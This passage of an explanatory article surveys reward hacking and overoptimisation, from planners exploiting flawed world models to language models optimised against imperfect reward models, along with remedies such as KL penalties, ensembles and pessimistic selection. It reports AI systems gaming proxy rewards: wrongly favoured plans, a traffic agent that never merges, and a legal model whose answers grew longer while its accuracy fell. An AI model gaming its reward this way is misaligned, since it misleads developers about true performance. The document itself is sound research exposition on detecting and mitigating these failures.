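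Too much noise makes the level too hard to learn. At a temperature of 1.30, the average real score fell by about a third, although scores varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation of 139 steps instead of 556. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, because the agents that scored highest inside the model were the worst in the real game.

### Reversed rankings

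Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define model exploitation by how two transition models rank policies. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy π if the transition model $T$ is correct. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

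The reward function is the same in the real environment $T$ and the learned model $T'$. The planner ranks π′ above π using $T'$, although π is better in $T$. Only the order of the values matters, so a model can predict every value badly and still avoid this error.

The Doom scores suggest such a reversal but don't prove one, because each agent's model score comes only from the temperature it trained at. To prove it for the model at 0.5, someone would have to run the successful agent from 1.15 in that model and find that it survives fewer than 2,060 steps. The model at 0.1 is close to what the paper calls *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value. A trivial model is useless for planning, but the definition excludes it because it can't reverse a ranking.

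A reversal can arise easily. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and presses either a good button or a useless one. In the first room, the good button leads to a prize worth 10 with probability 0.4. In the second room, the true probability is 0.22, but the transition model uses 0.2. If the agent presses the good button with probability $x$ in the first room and $y$ in the second, its true value is $2x + 1.1y$ and its predicted value is $2x + y$.

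A policy with $x$ = 0.5 and $y$ = 0 has a true value of 1 and a predicted value of 1. A policy with $x$ = 0 and $y$ = 0.95 has a true value of 1.045 and a predicted value of 0.95. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order. But the best policy is the same in the model and the real environment, which is to press the good button every time in both rooms, so a planner that finds this policy loses no true value.

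### Why almost any error produces a reversal

In the example, the true value rises fastest when $x$ and $y$ increase in the ratio 2 to 1.1, while the predicted value rises fastest when they increase in the ratio 2 to 1. Because these directions differ, some small change in the policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after that change form a reversed pair.

The general proof applies the same reasoning to every policy. In a finite problem, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. If the two models' directions of fastest improvement differ at any policy, the models rank some pair of nearby policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout some region, however small, they must agree everywhere because value has this form, and the two models then rank all policies identically.

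Exploitation is therefore unavoidable in any set of policies that contains a policy along with all small variations of its action probabilities, unless the two models rank all policies in the same order or one of the models is trivial. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets also contain such variations.

The paper's title is slightly stronger than its theorem. In the original two-state example, a transition model might give *try* a 40% chance of reaching A instead of 50%. This imperfect model still ranks policies by how often they try, so it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies. In problems with more choices, small errors can alter the ranking in many more ways.

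The definition follows one for reward hacking that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022, in which the transition model is fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem covers faults in both the transition model and the reward function. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also show that for every reversal caused by a transition model, some wrong reward function would cause the same reversal in the real environment. That reward function rewards each state and action according to how much more time the wrongly preferred policy spends there than the other policy does.

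Some reward errors change the ranking of policies in a way that no transition error can. Suppose one reward function rewards moving left in every state and another rewards moving right. They rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders. A transition error could not reverse the ranking, because it changes only which states the agent is predicted to reach, and neither reward function depends on the state.

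### Finite lists of policies

A planner may compare only a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones in a small problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that in that case, for any reward function, there is a non-trivial one that ranks the list differently but never reverses a pair, because it only creates or breaks ties. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition, that the occupancies of the listed policies don't all lie on one line. The proof works by gradually changing the reward function into its negative and stopping when the first pair of policies ties.

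This construction doesn't work for transition models. Probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1, so there is no negated transition model to move towards. The effect of a gradual change is also harder to control, because value is proportional to reward but depends on transition probabilities through a matrix inverse.

The paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and a reward of 1 for taking the right action in each state. One policy always takes the right action, another never does, and a third does so only in the first state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first policy is worth 10, the second is worth 0, and the third falls in between, whatever the transition probabilities. All transition models therefore rank the three policies alike, so no model ranks them differently without a reversal.

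No transition model could mislead a planner about these three policies, so this example is harmless. The counterexample shows that the guarantee for rewards doesn't carry over to transition models, but it doesn't show which finite lists of policies are safe for them.

### How large the loss can be

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that the planner will choose the worse policy of that pair, or how much it would lose by doing so. To separate serious reversals from negligible ones, the paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. In the example with two rooms, the true margin is only 0.045, so the reversal doesn't count if ε is 0.045 or more.

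The relaxed definition allows a guarantee. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the transition model puts in the wrong place after any action. No reversal exceeds ε as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, this *safe horizon* simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability is safe for 11 steps, and one that misplaces 0.01% is safe for 101. Planning about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

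The paper proves that this limit can't be improved, using a problem much like the two-state example. The agent starts in A and can never leave B once it gets there. It has two buttons. The safe button keeps it in A, and the leaky button moves it to B with 1% probability. The transition model swaps the effects of the two buttons, so the planner always presses the leaky one.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | True value of the safe button | True value of the leaky button | Share of value lost |
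|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

The transition model is equally wrong in every row, and the planner reverses the ranking of the same two policies. The size of the loss varies only with the horizon.

The size of a model's error is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared several wrong models of a three-state problem at a discount factor of 0.9, using policies that act with the same probabilities in every state. A model that misplaced up to 81% of the probability had a largest reversal of 0.66, while one that misplaced up to 64% had a largest reversal of 4.35. The theoretical limit was above 8.5 for both.

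A small ε doesn't guarantee a small loss. The definition requires both preferences to exceed ε, so it doesn't cover a model that favours the worse policy by less than ε when the true difference is large. Within the safe horizon, though, the loss is at most 2ε. The theorem uses Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma, which limits the error in every policy's predicted value to ε within that horizon.

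Shortening the horizon was already a known remedy. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) say that a planner overfits when it tailors behaviour to its model's errors, as a statistical method does when it fits the noise in its data. They prove that when a planner is restricted to a limited set of policies, its loss is at most the value lost through the restriction plus twice the largest error in predicted value within the set. A larger set reduces the first term and can increase the second. In random ten-state problems, planners did best with a moderately shortened horizon, or with policies that sometimes acted at random, and needed less shortening or randomness as data accumulated. Simpler policies can also help, although the Doom controller had only 1,088 parameters and still learned to extinguish fireballs.

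### Adversarial plans in released world models

The Doom agent dates from 2018, and its model learned from random play. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) looked for the same fault in DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, three recent world models released by their developers. These models predict a compressed description of the next image, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted final image is closest to a picture of the goal.

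The main planner in the study, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted distance to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan in a simulator. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts success but the plan fails.

On Wall, a task where the agent must go through a door to another room, DINO-WM's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates its distance from the goal, and further search finds more plans with underestimated distances. About 85% of a predicted difference between two candidate plans carried over to the real outcome after 10 rounds, but only 44%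 did after 20.

The researchers tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, this rate was at most 8%.

The model's own predictions hardly helped to identify the bad plans, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked right. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the predicted distance scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task with a robot arm. Other scores based on the predictions reached at most 0.63.

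Ordinary accuracy tests can also miss the problem. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers train a transition model to predict the next step but use it to earn reward, and accurate predictions don't ensure high reward. In a pole-balancing task, they altered about 1% of a trained model's parameters to make the planner do badly. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's predictions on test data became slightly more accurate.

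To repair the planner, Tian and colleagues added what they call a round-trip check. A small separate network estimates the sum of the five actions between two consecutive predicted states. If the planned actions have a different sum, the plan gets a penalty. The check compares sums because many different sequences of five actions can lead from one state to the same next state. It added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time and didn't require retraining the world model. The table gives the results for the seven combinations with high rates. MPPI, listed in the table, is another planner that samples action sequences.

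| World model, task and planner | Solved problems that the final plan lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
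| JEPA-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 14% | 71% | 75% |

Success rose in all seven, though the smallest gains weren't statistically significant. The check brought no significant gain in the six combinations with low rates, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before adding the check, how many solved problems a planner loses.

They also traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the stored positions recorded only one. DINO-WM learned both, and the planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, success without the check rose to 82%.

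### Repairing the transition model

The error on Wall came from wrong labels, but missing data may be a more common cause. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. Its predictions went wrong mostly in situations the data rarely covered. In an unfamiliar maze, for example, it might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.

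Three warning signals correlated with the size of the model's prediction errors on 9,000 recordings that the researchers kept out of training. The first measures how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. The second measures how unstable the prediction is while the model computes it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies between random draws.

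This looks more hopeful than the near-chance results on Wall and Cube, but the two studies used different scores and tested them on different things. In the Wall and Cube study, a planner had selected every plan for its promising predictions, while the recordings had not been selected this way. A signal that works on ordinary recordings may be less reliable after a planner has optimised against the model.

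Hansen and Wang also used the signals to decide where to collect more data. The agent imagined several courses of action, carried out the one with the strongest warning, and added the result to the training data. As few as 50 real runs were enough to adapt the model to a new environment.

If real runs are too dangerous or expensive, people may still be able to recognise impossible predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trains the transition model on labellers' choices of the more realistic of two imagined clips. If the model lets an agent pass through a maze wall, a labeller judging realism would reject that clip, whereas one judging task performance might choose it for the shortcut and so reinforce the exploit.

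RENEW collects comparisons mainly where the predictions of several copies of the model differ. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. Comparisons are inefficient for training a model from scratch, since it took about a million of them to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. A program with access to the correct transitions made the comparisons in place of human labellers, and the experiments measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model.

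### How each kind of error comes to light

When the Doom agent trained at temperature 0.5 enters the real game, it dies after about 200 steps instead of the predicted 2,060. The step count reveals the error without anyone having to judge the agent's performance. Each recorded step also provides a training example for the transition model, consisting of a state, an action and what happened next. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore propose that for harder tasks the agent should alternate between playing the real game, updating the model and training inside it again.

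Planners that act, observe and plan again benefit from this even without updating the model. On Wall, with searches of only 10 rounds, DINO-WM's first plan solved 54% of the problems. After the agent carried out that plan and made a second one from where it ended up, the share solved was 88%.

Observation can correct a transition model only if the agent reaches the situation the model gets wrong and records it accurately. Sutton's maze agents could keep using the old route without ever noticing the new shortcut, and DINO-WM learned a false rule from the wrong position labels on Wall. Some errors are also too dangerous to discover by experience. The RENEW paper cites a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving.

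An error in the reward model, such as the score of 1.2 for B in the two-state example, doesn't show up this way. The agent stays in B as the planner predicted, so a search for surprising transitions wouldn't find the error. A record of states and actions also contains no information about what the designer wants. Correcting the score requires a separate judgement of B, from a person or from an instrument that measures the true reward.

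Recorded outcomes can improve a reward model if they come with reliable rewards. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated driving that keeps updating its predictions of transitions, rewards and collision risk from its own driving. The planner does not update its estimates of long-term value, because only an expert driver can supply the correct answers for those. Its reward model updates still depend on the accuracy of the recorded rewards, as in the faulty sensor example in B.

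## Language models optimised against a reward model: what more search does

A language model that answers a single question doesn't need a learned transition model, because each step adds a piece of text to the text so far and the result is certain. So if an answer is worse than its score suggests, the error is in the reward model. Researchers can also vary the amount of search from one candidate answer to tens of thousands, which makes this a good setting for measuring how better planning affects results when the reward model is flawed.

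### The optimiser's curse

The overestimate grows with the amount of search. In the earlier example with a hundred worthless states, the highest noisy reading averaged about 2.5. With the same noise and plans that are all truly worth 0, the highest estimate averages about 1.5 for 10 plans and about 3.2 for 1,000. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

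In this example the disappointment doesn't lead to a worse choice, because every plan is equally good. When true values differ, searching helps find a better plan. The disappointment also shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of their figures.

Suppose the true values are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that half the variance in the scores comes from differences in true value and half from error. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans then has a score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1. The best-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. The chosen plan's true value is on average half its score, but it keeps rising as the planner searches more plans.

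A planner can use these proportions to halve every score, and the chosen plan will then be as good as its score on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recounts that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of correction. Halving every score doesn't change which plan comes first. The correction can change the choice only when some estimates are less reliable than others, because it lowers the less reliable ones more.

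### One overrated kind of plan

Now suppose the reward model scores ordinary plans exactly, but gives one plan in 1,000 a score of 10 when its true value is −3. The ordinary plans' values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a planner that finds an overrated plan will almost always choose it.

| Plans compared | Chance of meeting an overrated plan | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
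|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

With more search, the true value rises and then falls sharply, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A developer who tested the planner with 10 plans at a time would see the fault in about one search in a hundred.

More reward labels would reduce the optimiser's curse, but they don't help here if the labels for the overrated kind of answer contain the same mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

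### The curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in language models. Measuring the true reward would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they treated the score from a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, as the true reward.

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of these reward models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

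They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. This is planning one step ahead, where the candidate answers are the plans and *n* sets how thorough the search is. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

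To measure how far either method moves from the original model, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π₀(y) is the original probability of answer *y* and π(y) is the new one. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as the new policy favours answers that the original would rarely have given. For best-of-*n* sampling, the researchers calculated it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest number they tried.

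With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces them. The researchers call the decline *overoptimisation*. They chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

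According to the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 1,000 answers, the planner would have to compare about 50 billion before the result was no better than a single random answer. Reinforcement learning can reach a KL divergence that large without comparing so many answers, because each training step builds on the last.

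Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons, below which the reward models did hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but training four times on the same data did not.

Gao and colleagues think α falls short of the predicted gain largely because of random error. They think β mostly reflects answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

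Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-*n* sampling did for the same gain, but its gold score peaked higher. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-*n* sampling came close to that limit, and three popular training methods fell well short. These tests used the same reward for optimisation and evaluation, so they measure how efficiently each method raises the reward but not how well the reward reflects what people want.

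The 2022 experiments treated the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so the curves leave out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold for models that can.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed.

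In a set of *M* comparisons, at most 2*M* different answers appear. The data contains no information about any other answer, so a planner can't expect to do better than the best answer in the set. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. A limit of *K* nats on the KL divergence imposes a similar ceiling. Together they give

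$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and *p* is the chance that an answer in the data suits the current prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of the effective amount of data, extra optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may do harm. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

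To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold score reachable with each reward model grew in line with the square root of log *M*, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward models, growth in line with log *M* fitted about equally well. Growth in proportion to *M* or its square root fitted much worse.

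The fitted curve has no threshold at 2,000 comparisons, perhaps because newer pretrained models need less data to start learning preferences. The experiments included randomly flipped labels but not systematic errors, and the theory likewise assumes that comparisons come from the true reward with at most random noise. If raters consistently overrate one kind of answer, the true gain could be well below the ceiling.

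### When true reward keeps rising, levels off or collapses

True reward can level off without falling. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, the reward model gives every unlabelled answer an average score, so a planner that has used up the labelled data has no reason to prefer any of them. A neural network usually extrapolates from the answers it was trained on instead, and its errors on unfamiliar answers can be large.

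The effect of more optimisation depends heavily on how common the largest errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward keeps rising as the limits on optimisation loosen. The earlier example with equal variances is one such case.

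If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a very high score without improving. Suppose the probability that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers. If a policy produced such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, its average score would rise by about 20, while its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.08 nats. If it instead produced answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, its score would rise by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a rise of 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

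Almost all the answers stay the same, so the true reward stays close to its original level. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, since the policy has hardly changed.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for texts with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Producing the best text it found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the researchers measured only the scores, not the errors.

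Even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, the true value can collapse if the errors depend on the true reward. In the example with one overrated plan in 1,000, no error exceeds 13, so the errors are light-tailed, but the true value still collapses because the large errors all fall on bad plans. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models probably depend on the true reward too.

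*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as inevitable that true reward rises and then falls with more search, for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-*n* sampling. This can't apply to every kind of reward model error, since independent normal errors never produce a fall.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

A planner can also become more powerful without doing more search. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of varying capability in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained the agents on nine slightly wrong rewards, with at least one for each true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

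In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the agent is rewarded for average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the road. Larger networks learned to stop at the junction and never merge, which raised the average speed but did worse on the true reward. For example, if one car in 20 stands still and the others travel at 30 metres per second, the average is 28.5. If that car merges and everyone slows to 28, the average is 28.

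Capabilities other than size also mattered. Finer control of a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the agent's own reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information and slightly lowered the true reward, which included a political cost that the agent's own reward ignored. In the Atari game, longer training first raised both rewards, then lowered the true reward.

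A high correlation between the two rewards did not reliably prevent the true reward from falling. In most cases they were strongly positively correlated, even under the trained agent's own behaviour. A correlation describes how the rewards vary together across the situations a policy already encounters, and a more capable agent may find others.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, less capable agent. Guessing would score 50%, and one detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

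Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in language models, though they compared only two sizes. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Unlike these language models, which could already write good answers before optimisation, Pan and colleagues' agents had to discover their strategies during training, so network size could determine which ones they found.

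### Staying close to the original model

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence multiplied by a number λ. The best policy under this combined objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

so it multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its score. An error in the score therefore has an exponential effect. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2, that answer becomes about 7 times too likely, relative to correctly scored answers, when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5 it becomes 55 times too likely, and when λ is 0.2, about 22,000 times. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this relationship to explain why true reward falls when developers weaken the penalty too much.

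A strong penalty suppresses real improvements along with errors, because it applies whether or not a high score is deserved. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop, which requires some independent measure of true reward. A fixed limit on KL divergence is a poor substitute. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions, with these results early in training:

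| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Score on the reward being optimised | True accuracy on 84 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

Accuracy fell from the first of these checkpoints onwards, at divergences far below those in the 2022 curves. If the log gives an average per token, as training logs often do, the divergence for a whole answer would be larger. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. The model's answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

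Training a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these methods get worse in a similar way at high KL divergences.

Developers can also keep collecting labels and retrain the reward model, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their Atari agents. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance into *k* rounds would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The survey also reports diminishing gains from retraining.

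Another option is to limit the planner's power, one of the approaches that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews. In best-of-*n* sampling, this means choosing a smaller *n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the best amount of search.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If one overrates an answer by chance, the others probably won't. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two are pessimistic, because they lower an answer's score when its quality is uncertain.

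In this invented example, the disagreement penalty is half the variance of the scores.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Overrated by one model | 10, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.6 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Overrated by all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the planner has to choose between the first two answers, it picks the overrated one when it uses the mean and the sound one when it uses either pessimistic rule. If the third answer is available, the planner picks it under all three rules.

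Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. As in the 2022 experiments, a larger gold model supplied the labels, but in some tests the researchers flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement between human raters. They searched up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

With the pessimistic rules, best-of-*n* sampling showed no overoptimisation. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, taking the mean did not prevent overoptimisation.

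With an ensemble, reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and that larger penalty noticeably reduced performance. The conditions suited ensembles, however, because the flipped labels did not consistently favour any kind of answer.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues got less encouraging results using human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

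Reward models that disagree more make a better ensemble. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model was used to compare best-of-*n* choices with summaries from the original language model. It scored the best-of-*n* choice higher 85.3% of the time when a typical single reward model made the choice, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble whose members had separate pretraining runs.

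Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the data for one assistant task, about 8% of the answers were lists, and after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about 50% were. Summaries rewarded for quality became twice as long. Those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. Optimisation had moved the answers far from the training data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same direction, and their agreement made the scores look reliable.

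Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a matching theorem. As an ensemble grows, the true reward of the policy trained on its mean score approaches a limit set by the members' average error. The gap to that limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. An ensemble of 100 therefore has about a tenth of a single model's random error but the same shared bias.

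Pessimism is also possible without an ensemble. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-*n* sampling suffers from reward hacking when *n* is large. They propose a pessimistic method for selecting answers, and its performance doesn't decline as the search grows. The quality of its answers still depends on how often the original model produces good ones.

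### Reward errors that do little harm or even help

Despite these failures, moderate optimisation of an imperfect reward model often works. The gold score rose before it fell in the 2022 experiments, and even single reward models greatly improved the summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. Aouad and colleagues found that more data raised the best achievable gold score at every size of reward model they tried.

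Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why some errors in a reward model matter less than others. They analyse policy gradient methods, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the current average. In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the update for an answer equals its probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average.

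An error usually does no harm if the wrong score is still below the average, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. An error on a very unlikely answer has little effect, because the size of the push from training is proportional to the answer's probability. But the guarantee for unlikely answers weakens quickly as training continues, and it doesn't cover best-of-*n* sampling, where a large enough *n* will find the one plan in 1,000.

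Some reward model errors speed up learning, because accurate rewards can hold training near a mediocre answer. Suppose a model gives a poor answer worth 0 with probability 0.60, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 with probability 0.39, and an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.01. The average reward is 0.322. Training pushes each answer by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.39 × 0.478, or about 0.186, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.678, or about 0.007, for the excellent one. Training therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

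If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average drops to 0.01 and only the excellent answer is reinforced. The error doesn't mislead a thorough planner either, because the excellent answer still has the highest score.

These results also affect how developers should test reward models. The standard test counts how often a reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one, and treats all mistakes as equally bad. Shang and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes that their theory predicts will do harm. Their measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than the standard test did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The same reward model can help one language model and hinder another, depending on which answers each is likely to give at the start of training.

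## A chatbot trained on fallible ratings: bias that a planner can foresee and use

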